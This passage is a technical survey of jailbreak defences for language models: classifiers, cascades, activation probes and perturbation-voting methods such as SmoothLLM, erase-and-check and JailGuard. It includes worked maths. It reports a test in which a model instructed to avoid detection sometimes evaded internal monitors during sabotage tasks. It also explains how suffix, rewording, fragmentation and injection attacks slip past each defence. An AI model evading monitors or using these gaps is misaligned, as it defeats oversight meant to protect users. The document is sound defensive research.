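L = λ · L_NTP(t₁, …, t_T) + Σ_{k=1}^{T} L_BCE(y, p_k),

where p_k is the predicted probability of harm after k tokens. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −ln p_k for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p_k) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake costs a lot. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier close to its original training as a language model, and λ sets its weight.

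The simplest choice for p_k is the classifier's score at token k alone, σ(z_k), where z_k is a raw score called a logit and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a probability. But this doesn't match how the service uses the score. Once the service has stopped an answer, a lower score on a later token can't restart it. Sharma and colleagues therefore also used the highest score so far, the cumulative maximum:

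p_k = max_{j ≤ k} σ(z_j).

If the scores on three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the cumulative maximum is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. For a harmless answer, the three cross-entropy terms add up to about 1.5 with the plain scores and 2.5 with the cumulative maximum. The classifier is penalized for its false alarm again at every later token, which is appropriate because a service with a threshold of 0.5 would have cut off a harmless answer. For a harmful answer, the sum falls from about 4.3 to 3.0, because one confident detection is enough and the cumulative maximum ignores the lower score that follows.

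Using the cumulative maximum can make training unstable, because the later tokens all depend on a single score and training adjusts the classifier only through that token. Anthropic started with the plain scores and gradually shifted to the cumulative maximum over the first three quarters of training.

An output classifier can correctly block an answer but do so too late, after the user has already received harmful text. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues ran the system on 10,000 answers from jailbreak attempts, of which it blocked 96.7%. They then cut each answer that the output classifier had blocked at the token where it was flagged, and used a language model to judge whether the text up to that point was already harmful. It was harmful in 117 answers, or 1.17% of all attempts, in addition to the 3.3% that the system never blocked.

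The service also has to stop sending an answer promptly once the classifier flags it. During the prototype's test, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it. One tester's apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on this error.

### Where the 23.7% comes from

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the two classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model.

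Sharma and colleagues calculated the figure from Anthropic's public prices per token, using 1,000 real exchanges that averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The input classifier reads the whole input and produces one token. The output classifier reads the answer and produces none, since its score comes directly from its internal values. The input therefore made up about 97% of the tokens the classifiers read, and almost all of the extra cost came from reading prompts. A service with short prompts and long answers would have a different overhead.

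The calculation also assumes that the output classifier reads each finished answer once. In practice it scores the answer in pieces, which takes about the same amount of computation only if the service stores the classifier's intermediate results instead of starting from the beginning each time.

### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in checking inputs and outputs separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, call the first type of attack reconstruction attacks. These scatter the parts of a harmful request through a longer harmless text so that the input classifier doesn't recognise it. The second type, output obfuscation, makes the model word its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the question.

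Disguises like these also impair the model's performance. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but it got only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined fragmented requests with disguised answers. Cunningham and colleagues see the difference between the two attacks as a worrying sign that attackers could find disguises that impair the model less.

Their solution was the exchange classifier, which first reads the prompt, as the input classifier did, and then reads the answer in small batches of tokens together with everything that came before. A disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the question that set up the disguise. A request split into fragments also tends to become recognisable once the model starts putting them together.

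The exchange classifier required no new training method, because the existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. The service can keep the classifier's computations for the conversation so far and process only the new tokens. Even so, the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate input and output classifiers, because a model the size of Claude Haiku now read the answers instead of a smaller one. Testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as they had with the separate classifiers.

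### A cheap check before the expensive one

Very few chatbot users ask about weapons, so running the best classifier on every exchange wastes most of the money spent on it. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a small classifier scores every exchange and a larger one scores only those the small one flags. The service blocks an answer only if the larger classifier also flags the exchange.

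A false alarm in a single-stage system denies someone an answer, whereas one from the first stage of a cascade only adds some computation. Anthropic could therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, even though this also flagged many harmless exchanges. But it couldn't make the first stage arbitrarily weak, because an attack that the small classifier misses never reaches the larger one.

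If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of exchanges, then the average cost is

C = c₁ + e · c₂.

Anthropic's first-stage model cost about a third as much as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. Setting c₂ to 1 gives

C = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

The cascade therefore uses 43% as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that (0.33 of the 0.43).

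Any large further saving has to come from the first stage. Halving the number of flagged exchanges would reduce the cost only from 0.43 to 0.38, while a free first stage would reduce it to 0.10.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Replacing Claude Haiku 3.5 with a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 and using more efficient software gave a threefold reduction by themselves. Combined with the 2.3-fold saving calculated above, this would give a reduction of about sevenfold, so the rounded figures for price and traffic must slightly overstate the cascade's saving, which was probably closer to a factor of two.

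### Probes on the protected model

An almost free first stage is possible because the protected model has already done most of the work. To write an answer, it has to process the conversation, and at every token each of its layers produces hidden states, also called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b,

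where ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W contains the weights and b is a constant. The probability of harm is σ(z_t). The activations come from the protected model, and training the probe sets only W and b.

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

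One assumption in Ball and colleagues' theorem also doesn't apply to a probe, because a probe uses the internals of the model it protects. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a probe can detect what an outside filter can't. But only someone who runs the model can use a probe on it, and each new model needs a new probe because its activations mean something different.

The formula is simple, but training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson and only one goes on to a dangerous subject, standard training labels the lesson harmful in one case and harmless in the other. The probe therefore learns to score the lesson 0.5, even though nothing in it is harmful.

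Anthropic made two changes to deal with this and with random jumps in the score. The first is logit smoothing, which replaces each logit by the average over the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) · Σ_{k=0}^{M−1} z_{t−k}.

Cunningham and colleagues used M = 16. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, the high value alone corresponds to a probability of over 99.9%, but the average is −3.25, which corresponds to about 4%. One odd token therefore can't stop an answer, but a steady run of high scores still can. In deployment, Anthropic uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

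The second change gives each token a different weight in the loss:

L = Σ_t w_t · L_BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ).

Tokens with high scores get most of the weight. The constant τ determines how strongly the loss concentrates on them, and Anthropic set it to 1. If there were only two positions, with smoothed logits of −3 during the chemistry lesson and 2 later on, their weights would be 0.7% and 99.3%. If the exchange is harmful, the low score on the lesson adds almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to raise that score. If the exchange is harmless, the high score later on gets nearly the full penalty.

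The weighted loss has much the same purpose as the cumulative maximum, but it lets several tokens contribute to training at once. When Cunningham and colleagues tried both methods on probes, the weighted loss with smoothing worked better than the cumulative maximum, and better than either the weighted loss or smoothing alone. The attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4% when it read every layer and higher when it read fewer.

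That result comes from about 7,000 exchanges that people wrote to obtain information about weapons. With every detector set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, the probe did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. But the test was static, and Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if a detector flagged it at any point, even if harmful text might already have appeared. The attacks' true success rate could therefore be higher. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

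### Combining the probe with a classifier

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone. They tend to make different mistakes. Their rankings of the jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of the two separate classifiers did. Two language models that read the same text and were trained on the same examples may well miss the same attacks, while a probe uses different information.

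Anthropic's production system uses the probe twice. It scores every exchange as the protected model answers, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the service runs the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The final score is then a weighted average of the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a "shadow deployment" that recorded what the classifiers would have done. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Since the first stage uses almost no compute, the cascade formula gives a compute figure of about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This matches the eightfold reduction they report.

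Cunningham and colleagues also mention a hundredfold saving over running the classifier on everything, but that figure comes from their collection of exchanges about weapons. Of real traffic, 5.5% reaches the second stage, so the saving there is about eighteenfold.

The different reductions are easy to confuse because they have different baselines. This table puts the four systems from the 2026 paper on one scale, where 100 is the cost of Anthropic's older pair of classifiers:

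| System | Runs on every exchange | Runs on flagged exchanges | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Haiku 3.5 on the prompt, a smaller model on the answer | – | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Haiku 3.5 on both | – | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Small internal model | Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 |
| Production system | Linear probe | Haiku 4.5 and the probe | 3.5 |

The 5.4-fold reduction is from 150 to 27.8, and the "40x" reduction is from 150 to 3.5. Both are measured against the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. The production system uses about 1/29 as much compute as the older pair.

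The 23.7% in the first paper is relative to the cost of the protected model, which is yet another baseline. If the older pair in the table also added 23.7% to that cost, the production system would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because Anthropic had changed both the classifiers and the protected model by then. Still, a company that runs its own model can probably afford this kind of detector.

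### Similar classifiers at OpenAI

OpenAI has adopted a similar design. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the models in July, two of the three GPT-5.6 models have activation classifiers for sensitive subjects. These classifiers can intervene while the model is writing. OpenAI also scans "certain conversations" to block unsafe answers in real time and uses other automated systems to look for patterns across conversations.

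According to a blog post about the card by NeuralTrust, a security vendor, the service pauses an answer when an activation classifier raises an alarm, and a separate check decides whether to continue. A two-stage monitor also runs alongside the activation classifier. A fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a slower model assesses them. The post is a second-hand source, but the design resembles the one that Cunningham and colleagues describe from OpenAI's earlier documents.

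The first stage of OpenAI's cascade identifies a subject, so it has to send ordinary biology questions to the second stage along with dangerous ones. Anthropic's first stage can ignore most biology homework because it checks for signs of a jailbreak attempt. A subject is presumably easier to recognise than an attack, so OpenAI's first stage may miss fewer dangerous questions but send more harmless ones to the second stage.

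In September 2026, OpenAI applied classifiers to a different problem, unauthorised behaviour by the model itself, with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as having critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a system that checks the model's reasoning and actions for such behaviour and automatically stops suspicious activity. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may be asked to review the action, while a task running through the programming interface stops. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the monitoring covers all external use of the model with tools and requires significant compute.

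These monitors are meant to catch a model that exceeds its authority with no attacker involved. They might also catch some prompt injections, since an agent that follows a stranger's instructions may take actions that its user never authorised. But a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning depends on how much that reasoning reveals. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, and it was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

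## Voting over altered copies of a prompt, and what can be proved about it

Most perturbation tests rely on the protected model's own safety training rather than on labelled examples of attacks. They alter the prompt to try to break the attack while leaving the harmful request intact, so that the model refuses the request.

### Why an attack might break first

The usual argument that attacks are more fragile than ordinary requests starts from how attackers find jailbreaks. Most wordings of a harmful request fail, so an attacker has to try many before one works. The search algorithm GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), for example, uses about 256,000 queries to build a single suffix, a string that the attacker adds to the end of a request. In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) conclude that working jailbreaks are rare among failed ones,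 so a slight change usually makes a working one fail.

The argument is incomplete because a long search shows that working prompts are rare, but not that prompts close to a working one fail. Whether they do depends on how the attack works.

The assumption holds well for GCG, because its suffixes work only with their precise characters. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tested GCG suffixes on two open models. Unaltered suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Some kinds of random change to 10% of a suffix's characters brought the success rate below 1%.

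Attacks that work through their meaning are harder to disrupt by changing characters. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the protected model answers it. The resulting prompts are fluent and often have a fictional setting, and a model can follow a story despite a few typos. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it reduced the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) changed increasing numbers of characters and measured how often attacks still worked. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher value.

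The assumption also fits many prompt injections badly. A plain sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve the candidate still makes sense with two letters wrong. Even if a change breaks the injection, the model then carries out its assigned task, so a defence that looks for refusals won't find any. JailGuard avoids this second problem by comparing the model's answers to the altered copies with each other.

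### SmoothLLM step by step

Robey and colleagues designed SmoothLLM with suffix attacks in mind. For each prompt, the service takes five steps:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It can insert new characters, swap existing ones for random ones, or overwrite one continuous patch. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the service doesn't know whether the prompt contains an attack or where.
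2. It sends every copy to the protected model.
3. It labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. The simplest method looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts every other answer as a jailbreak. A language model can also do the labelling.
4. It takes a vote. The verdict is "jailbreak" only if more than half of the answers have that label.
5. It returns one of the answers that agree with the verdict, chosen at random.

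The last step means that SmoothLLM doesn't block a prompt outright. If most copies still jailbreak the model, the user receives a harmful answer.

When the defense swapped characters in eight or more copies of the prompt, fewer than 1% of GCG attacks succeeded on either Vicuna or Llama 2. With only two copies and 10% of the characters swapped, the success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

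The two-copy figures are hard to reconcile with the under-1% rate for a single altered suffix, since an attack must still work in both copies to win the vote. Labelling may explain part of the discrepancy. Robey and colleagues found that the model's replies to heavily altered prompts were often complaints about unrelated words and symbols, and that several common judges count such replies as jailbreaks.

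Harmless users also get less accurate answers, because the model answers an altered copy of their question. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a set of common-sense questions about the physical world, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Robey and colleagues propose a variant that uses a stricter vote and then returns the model's answer to the original prompt. As printed, the rule returns that answer whenever at least one copy fails to jailbreak the model, which would give most attackers what they wanted. Presumably they meant to return it only when the model has answered every copy without refusing.

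### How a vote changes the odds

Suppose each altered copy has a probability α of breaking the attack. SmoothLLM alters the copies independently, so the number of copies that break the attack follows the binomial distribution, just like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin:

P(at least r of N copies break the attack) = Σ_{t=r}^{N} C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^{N−t},

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

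With eight copies, a majority means at least five. If α is 0.2, a majority of the copies break the attack only 1.0% of the time. If α is 0.7, they do so 80.6% of the time. SmoothLLM is slightly more favourable to the defender than this, because the attacker needs more than half of the votes and a four-to-four tie counts as a successful defence. The sum therefore starts at four:

| Rule | α = 0.2 | α = 0.7 |
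|---|---|---|
| One copy, no vote | 20% | 70% |
| At least one of two copies | 36% | 91% |
| At least four of eight copies (SmoothLLM) | 5.6% | 94.2% |
| At least five of eight copies | 1.0% | 80.6% |

With enough copies, a majority vote is almost certain to succeed if α is above one half and almost certain to fail if α is below it. Against a sturdy attack with α = 0.2, voting over eight copies protects the model much less often than using one copy would, and takes eight times as much computation. An operator who expects fluent attacks would do better to act even when only a minority of the copies are refused.

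### What the guarantee assumes

To turn the vote into a guarantee, Robey and colleagues need to know α. They assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix change and works otherwise. Then α is the probability that at least k of them change.

Suppose a prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and SmoothLLM swaps M characters at random. Then

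α = Σ_{i=k}^{min(M, m_S)} [C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)] · D(i, k).

The expression in square brackets is the probability that exactly i of the M swapped positions lie in the suffix. D(i, k) is the probability that at least k of those i characters change, since a random replacement is occasionally the same as the original. Robey and colleagues mistakenly print C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i), the correct term, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra use.

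The result depends heavily on k. In Robey and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, and replacements came from an alphabet of 100. Suppose SmoothLLM swaps 5% of the characters, which is eight. By the corrected formula, if k is 2, a copy breaks the attack about 99% of the time, and a vote over eight copies almost always succeeds. If k is 5, a copy breaks the attack about 50% of the time, and the vote succeeds about 64% of the time. If k is 8, a copy breaks the attack less than 1% of the time, and the vote practically never succeeds. Swapping 10% of the characters when k is 8 raises α to 78% and the vote's success rate to 98%.

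But a defender doesn't know k for the next attacker's suffix. The vote is guaranteed to stop an attack that is fragile enough, but the guarantee doesn't establish whether a particular attack is that fragile.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra also show that the assumption is false as stated. When they changed more and more characters in GCG suffixes, the success rate didn't drop to zero at some value of k. It fell along a curve and levelled off above zero. For swaps on Llama 2, the curve was approximately

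success rate after i changes = 0.292 · e^(−0.376i) + 0.013.

This shape makes sense if an attack depends on a few critical characters and each random change has some chance of hitting one.

They therefore replace k-unstable with "(k, ε)-unstable", which means that an attack still succeeds with a probability of at most ε after k or more changes. The new bound is

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k of the suffix's characters change).

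In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation accepts an ε of 0.05. The curve falls to that level at six changes, so k is 6. In a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, swapping 24 characters changes at least six in the suffix about 98% of the time, so α is at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies to stop 95% of attacks, but by their formula two would be enough, because an attack would survive in both only about 0.5% of the time.

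That is too optimistic, because the binomial formula needs the probability for one particular prompt, and the curve is an average over many attack prompts. Suppose 95 out of 100 attacks always break and the other five never do. The average α is 0.95, so the formula predicts two copies will stop 99.75% of attacks. However many copies are used, they actually stop 95%, because the same five attacks survive in every copy. The curve also starts at a success rate of only about 30% for zero changes, so most of the prompts behind it probably never worked. Among those that did, the share that survives six changes would be closer to 14% than to 5%.

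The relaxed bound is still more realistic than the original, since an operator can measure ε on known attacks, but it applies only to attacks that resemble the ones measured. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say the curve has to be refitted for each combination of model, attack and type of change.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on how fragile the attack is. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, which can be any classifier that labels text as harmful or safe. To defend against suffixes of up to d tokens, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d. It flags the prompt if the filter labels any of these texts harmful.

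To prove this, let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags on its own. An attacker adds a suffix A of ℓ tokens, where ℓ is at most d, and submits P + A. At some point erase-and-check removes exactly ℓ tokens from the end, leaving P. The filter flags P, so erase-and-check flags P + A.

Nothing in the proof depends on which tokens the attacker chose. The guarantee therefore also holds against someone who has a copy of the filter and has spent months searching for the best suffix. If the filter's verdict is partly random, the same reasoning gives

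P(erase-and-check flags P + A) ≥ P(filter flags P).

Kumar and colleagues could therefore work out the guaranteed detection rate by measuring the filter on plain harmful prompts, without running any attacks. Llama 2, instructed to classify texts, flagged 92% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained as a classifier, flagged all 120 prompts in its test set. Those prompts and the harmful prompts in its training data all came from AdvBench, so the perfect score is only weak evidence that it would detect other kinds of harmful requests.

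For a suffix of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check needs 21 filter calls, one for the whole prompt and one for each of the 20 remainders. The number grows quickly if the attacker can put the extra tokens elsewhere. If they form one block at an unknown position, the method has to try every starting point and every length, which takes roughly n · d calls for a prompt of n tokens. If they can be scattered anywhere, it has to try every set of up to d tokens:

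number of calls = Σ_{i=0}^{d} C(n, i).

For a submitted prompt of 100 tokens, the counts are as follows:

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Filter calls |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3, scattered anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 20, scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Checking a prompt for scattered tokens took an average of 4.6 seconds for up to four tokens and 28 seconds for up to six, even with the fast DistilBERT filter and a data-centre processor. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, so the first two rows matter more for now.

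### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that the filter flags the harmful request when it appears alone, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks built on requests that Llama 2 misses in plain form. Llama 2 misses 8% of the requests in AdvBench, and probably a larger share of requests that take expert knowledge to recognise as harmful.

The filter raises more false alarms, because every extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would flag 19% of harmless prompts. In practice the shortened prompts resemble each other, so the mistakes overlap. Deletion can also make a harmless prompt look harmful, as when "Explain how to break into the film industry" loses its last three words.

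Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts, labelled as safe. In the suffix version, erase-and-check passed at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But ChatGPT had written those prompts, and Lin, Niu and colleagues later measured a much larger loss of usefulness on ordinary instructions.

The guarantee also covers only attacks that add tokens to a harmful request. When the fan asks the film studio's chatbot for a story that gives away an ending, the prompt doesn't contain the original question, so deleting tokens can't uncover it. The filter might still recognise the story request as a problem, but without help from the deletions. The guarantee doesn't cover suffixes longer than d tokens either.

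An injection can defeat the method for a different reason. If the attacker appended an instruction to a harmless document, deleting the instruction leaves only the harmless document.

### Checking fewer remainders

Kumar and colleagues also tested versions that need less computation but lack the guarantee. They adapted GCG to search for suffixes that fool the DistilBERT filter. When no tokens were deleted, 20-token suffixes made the filter pass every harmful prompt. RandEC, which checks a random sample of the remainders, detected more than 90% of the attacks with a 30% sample.

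This result is more evidence that the suffixes are fragile. For a suffix of 20 tokens, only one of the 20 remainders is the original prompt, and a 30% sample includes it only 30% of the time. RandEC must therefore have caught most of these attacks in remainders that still contained part of the suffix, so cutting off a piece of the suffix was usually enough to make the attack fail.

A second version, GreedyEC, repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most increases the filter's harm score. It doesn't require knowing where the attacker put the extra tokens. After nine rounds it detected over 94% of the attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts. Both versions took less than a tenth of a second per prompt. However, an attacker who knows about them might find suffixes that still evade detection, and no theorem rules this out.

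### Dropping tokens at random

*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes RA-LLM ("robustly aligned LLM"), which combines deletion with voting. RA-LLM first sends the original prompt to the protected model. If the model refuses, RA-LLM rejects the prompt. Otherwise, it makes 20 copies, randomly drops 30% of the tokens from each and checks the first few words of the model's answers for refusals. It rejects the prompt if the model refuses more than 20% of the copies (at least five).

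This rule catches more of the attacks that survive most alterations than a majority vote does. If each copy has a 0.2 probability of triggering a refusal, at least five of the 20 copies will do so about 37% of the time, and the prompt will be rejected. SmoothLLM's vote over eight copies would reject it 5.6% of the time. But the low threshold also makes it easier to reject harmless prompts, because dropping words can make a question incomprehensible. "Do you like apples?" might become "Do you apples?", and the model's reply that it can't answer looks like a refusal. If the model refused 10% of the copies of a harmless prompt, RA-LLM would reject the prompt about 4% of the time. When it accepts a prompt, though, the user receives the answer to the original question.

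In Cao and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, RA-LLM reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 98.7% to 10.7%, and that of popular handwritten jailbreaks from 98.7% to 12.0%. The handwritten jailbreaks are fluent text, so the fragility assumption fits them badly. RA-LLM probably stopped most of them because removing 30% of the tokens disturbs a prompt much more than a few typos do, and because a few refusals are enough to reject a prompt. The share of harmless requests that received an answer fell from 99.3% to 98.7% on Vicuna and from 95.3% to 92.0% on Guanaco, another open model.

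Cao and colleagues also prove a theorem, but at the default settings it applies only to attacks that add a single token, so the case for RA-LLM rests on its experimental results. The theorem requires the model to refuse randomly shortened versions of the plain harmful request with a probability greater than t + c, where t is the threshold of 0.2 and c is the probability that at least one of the attacker's tokens survives the dropping. No probability can exceed 1, so c has to be below 0.8, which means that all of the attacker's tokens have to be dropped together more than 20% of the time. When 30% of the tokens are dropped, a single added token disappears 30% of the time, but two disappear together less than 9% of the time.

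### Rewording the prompt

Random edits damage harmless prompts because they ignore meaning. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, keep SmoothLLM's vote but have a language model reword each copy. They use seven transformations: correcting spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting.

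Different transformations suit different attacks. Correcting the spelling replaces much of a GCG suffix with ordinary words but leaves a fluent jailbreak almost unchanged. A summary can remove the fictional setting that made a jailbreak work, so the model receives a bare harmful request. The gentlest changes are best for harmless prompts. Ji and colleagues therefore train a small network to choose transformations for each prompt, rewarding it when the model refuses an attack and when it answers a harmless question correctly. They report better protection against GCG, PAIR and a third attack, AutoDAN, than earlier defences that degraded ordinary answers about as much.

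The transformations don't always preserve the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the past-tense rule turns an instruction to write a film review into a statement that someone wrote one. The method also needs two model calls for each copy, one to reword it and one to answer it. The rewording model, like Llama Guard, has to read the suspect text, so a hidden instruction could in principle interfere with it.

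## JailGuard: flagging a prompt when the answers to its altered copies disagree

SmoothLLM and RA-LLM check for refusals, but a model rarely refuses when the alterations stop a prompt injection from working. JailGuard instead compares the model's answers to the altered copies with each other and flags the prompt if any two differ too much. Zhang and colleagues first released it in 2023 and published the peer-reviewed version in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in December 2025.

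### From eight answers to one number

JailGuard makes N altered copies of a prompt, eight by default, and sends each to the protected model. It then measures how much the answers differ.

It starts by turning each answer into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A software library called spaCy has a vector for each word, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. JailGuard averages the vectors of all the words in an answer. The similarity of answers i and j is the cosine of the angle between their average vectors V_i and V_j:

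S_ij = (V_i · V_j) / (‖V_i‖ ‖V_j‖).

Identical answers have a similarity of 1. Averaging ignores word order, so "the gardener robbed the detective" and "the detective robbed the gardener" also have a similarity of 1.

Each answer now has a row of N similarities, including its similarity of 1 to itself. JailGuard divides each row by its sum:

Q_i(k) = S_ik / Σ_m S_im.

The numbers in a row now add up to 1, like the probabilities in a distribution. JailGuard can therefore compare two rows using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

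D_ij = Σ_k Q_i(k) · ln( Q_i(k) / Q_j(k) ).

The divergence is 0 if the rows are identical. D_ij and D_ji can differ, so JailGuard calculates both for every pair. It flags the prompt if any of these values reaches the threshold, which is 0.02 for text.

Suppose there are three answers. The first two have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and the third has a similarity of 0.60 to both. The first row is 1, 0.95 and 0.60, which becomes 0.392, 0.373 and 0.235 after division by 2.55. The third row is 0.60, 0.60 and 1, which becomes 0.273, 0.273 and 0.455. The divergence between them is

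D_13 = 0.392 · ln(0.392/0.273) + 0.373 · ln(0.373/0.273) + 0.235 · ln(0.235/0.455) ≈ 0.10.

The divergence in the other direction is about 0.12. Both values are well above 0.02, so JailGuard flags the prompt. If the three similarities are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96, the rows are almost the same and the largest divergence is about 0.001, so the prompt passes.

JailGuard can flag a prompt because of a single outlier among eight answers. If the other seven are identical, the outlier's similarity to them only has to fall below about 0.75.

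In Zhang and colleagues' examples, the lottery-scam injection had a divergence of 1.12 and a jailbreak had 0.22. A harmless request for a web page showing a fake chatbot conversation stayed between 0.002 and 0.013, although the word "fake" misled some of the other detectors they tested. The way of measuring similarity seems to matter little. Two other ways of turning answers into vectors changed the average accuracy by less than two percentage points, and replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a simpler squared difference lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.2% on a sample of 1,000 prompts.

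### When all the answers agree

If the alterations break a jailbreak in all eight copies, the model refuses every time and the answers diverge little. JailGuard therefore also flags a prompt whenever all the answers contain stock refusal phrases, regardless of divergence. This rule should block few harmless prompts that would otherwise have been answered, because a model that refuses all eight copies would probably have refused the original too.

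JailGuard has no such rule for injections. If the alterations disable a hidden instruction in every copy, the model carries out its assigned task all eight times, so the answers agree and none is a refusal. JailGuard passes the prompt, and the injection can still work if the service then answers the original. A service could close this gap by including the answer to the unaltered prompt in the comparison.

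JailGuard also misses attacks that survive in every copy, because the harmful answers agree. Jailbreaks that work through their meaning often survive changes to a few characters. When *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested SmoothLLM against such attacks on six models, the outcome depended on the model, not the noise. JailGuard has the same problem if it alters only characters, which is one reason it also uses other kinds of changes.

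### Choosing the alterations

Zhang and colleagues wrote eight programs for altering text, which they call mutators. Four of them make random character changes. One deletes characters, one replaces them with a placeholder, one inserts the placeholder between them, and one inserts punctuation marks. A fifth swaps words for synonyms, and a sixth translates the prompt into a random language and back.

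JailGuard changes prompts much less than SmoothLLM does. Its deletion, replacement and insertion mutators act at each character with a probability of 0.005, or about five edits in a prompt of 1,000 characters. SmoothLLM, in the setting used for comparison, changes 10% of the characters. Lighter changes are enough for JailGuard because only one answer has to differ, and heavier changes would also alter the answers to harmless prompts.

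At this rate, a 60-character question has a 74% chance of staying unchanged, while a long jailbreak template is almost always changed somewhere. JailGuard may therefore be partly detecting prompt length. If so, long harmless prompts, such as a question with a report pasted below it, would raise more false alarms than short ones.

The last two mutators focus on parts of the prompt that are likely to matter. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many role-play jailbreaks repeat the same names and instructions. The targeted mutators therefore count how often each word occurs, score each sentence by adding up its words' counts, and select the three highest-scoring sentences. They then insert or overwrite characters in those sentences with a probability of 0.025, five times the usual rate. If the three sentences contain 300 of a prompt's 1,000 characters, the expected number of edits rises from 5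 to 11, with 7.5 of them in the selected sentences.

The selection is crude. Each sentence's score is a sum, so a long sentence full of common words can outrank a shorter, more important one. Attackers who know the rule can also manipulate the selection, although this lowered the targeted mutators' performance by at most six percentage points in a small test.

By default, JailGuard picks a mutator at random for each copy. It uses targeted insertion with a probability of 0.52, and punctuation insertion and translation with a probability of 0.24 each. With eight copies, there is an 89% chance that at least one is a translation. Having a translated copy helps against long templates, where inserting a few characters may have no effect.

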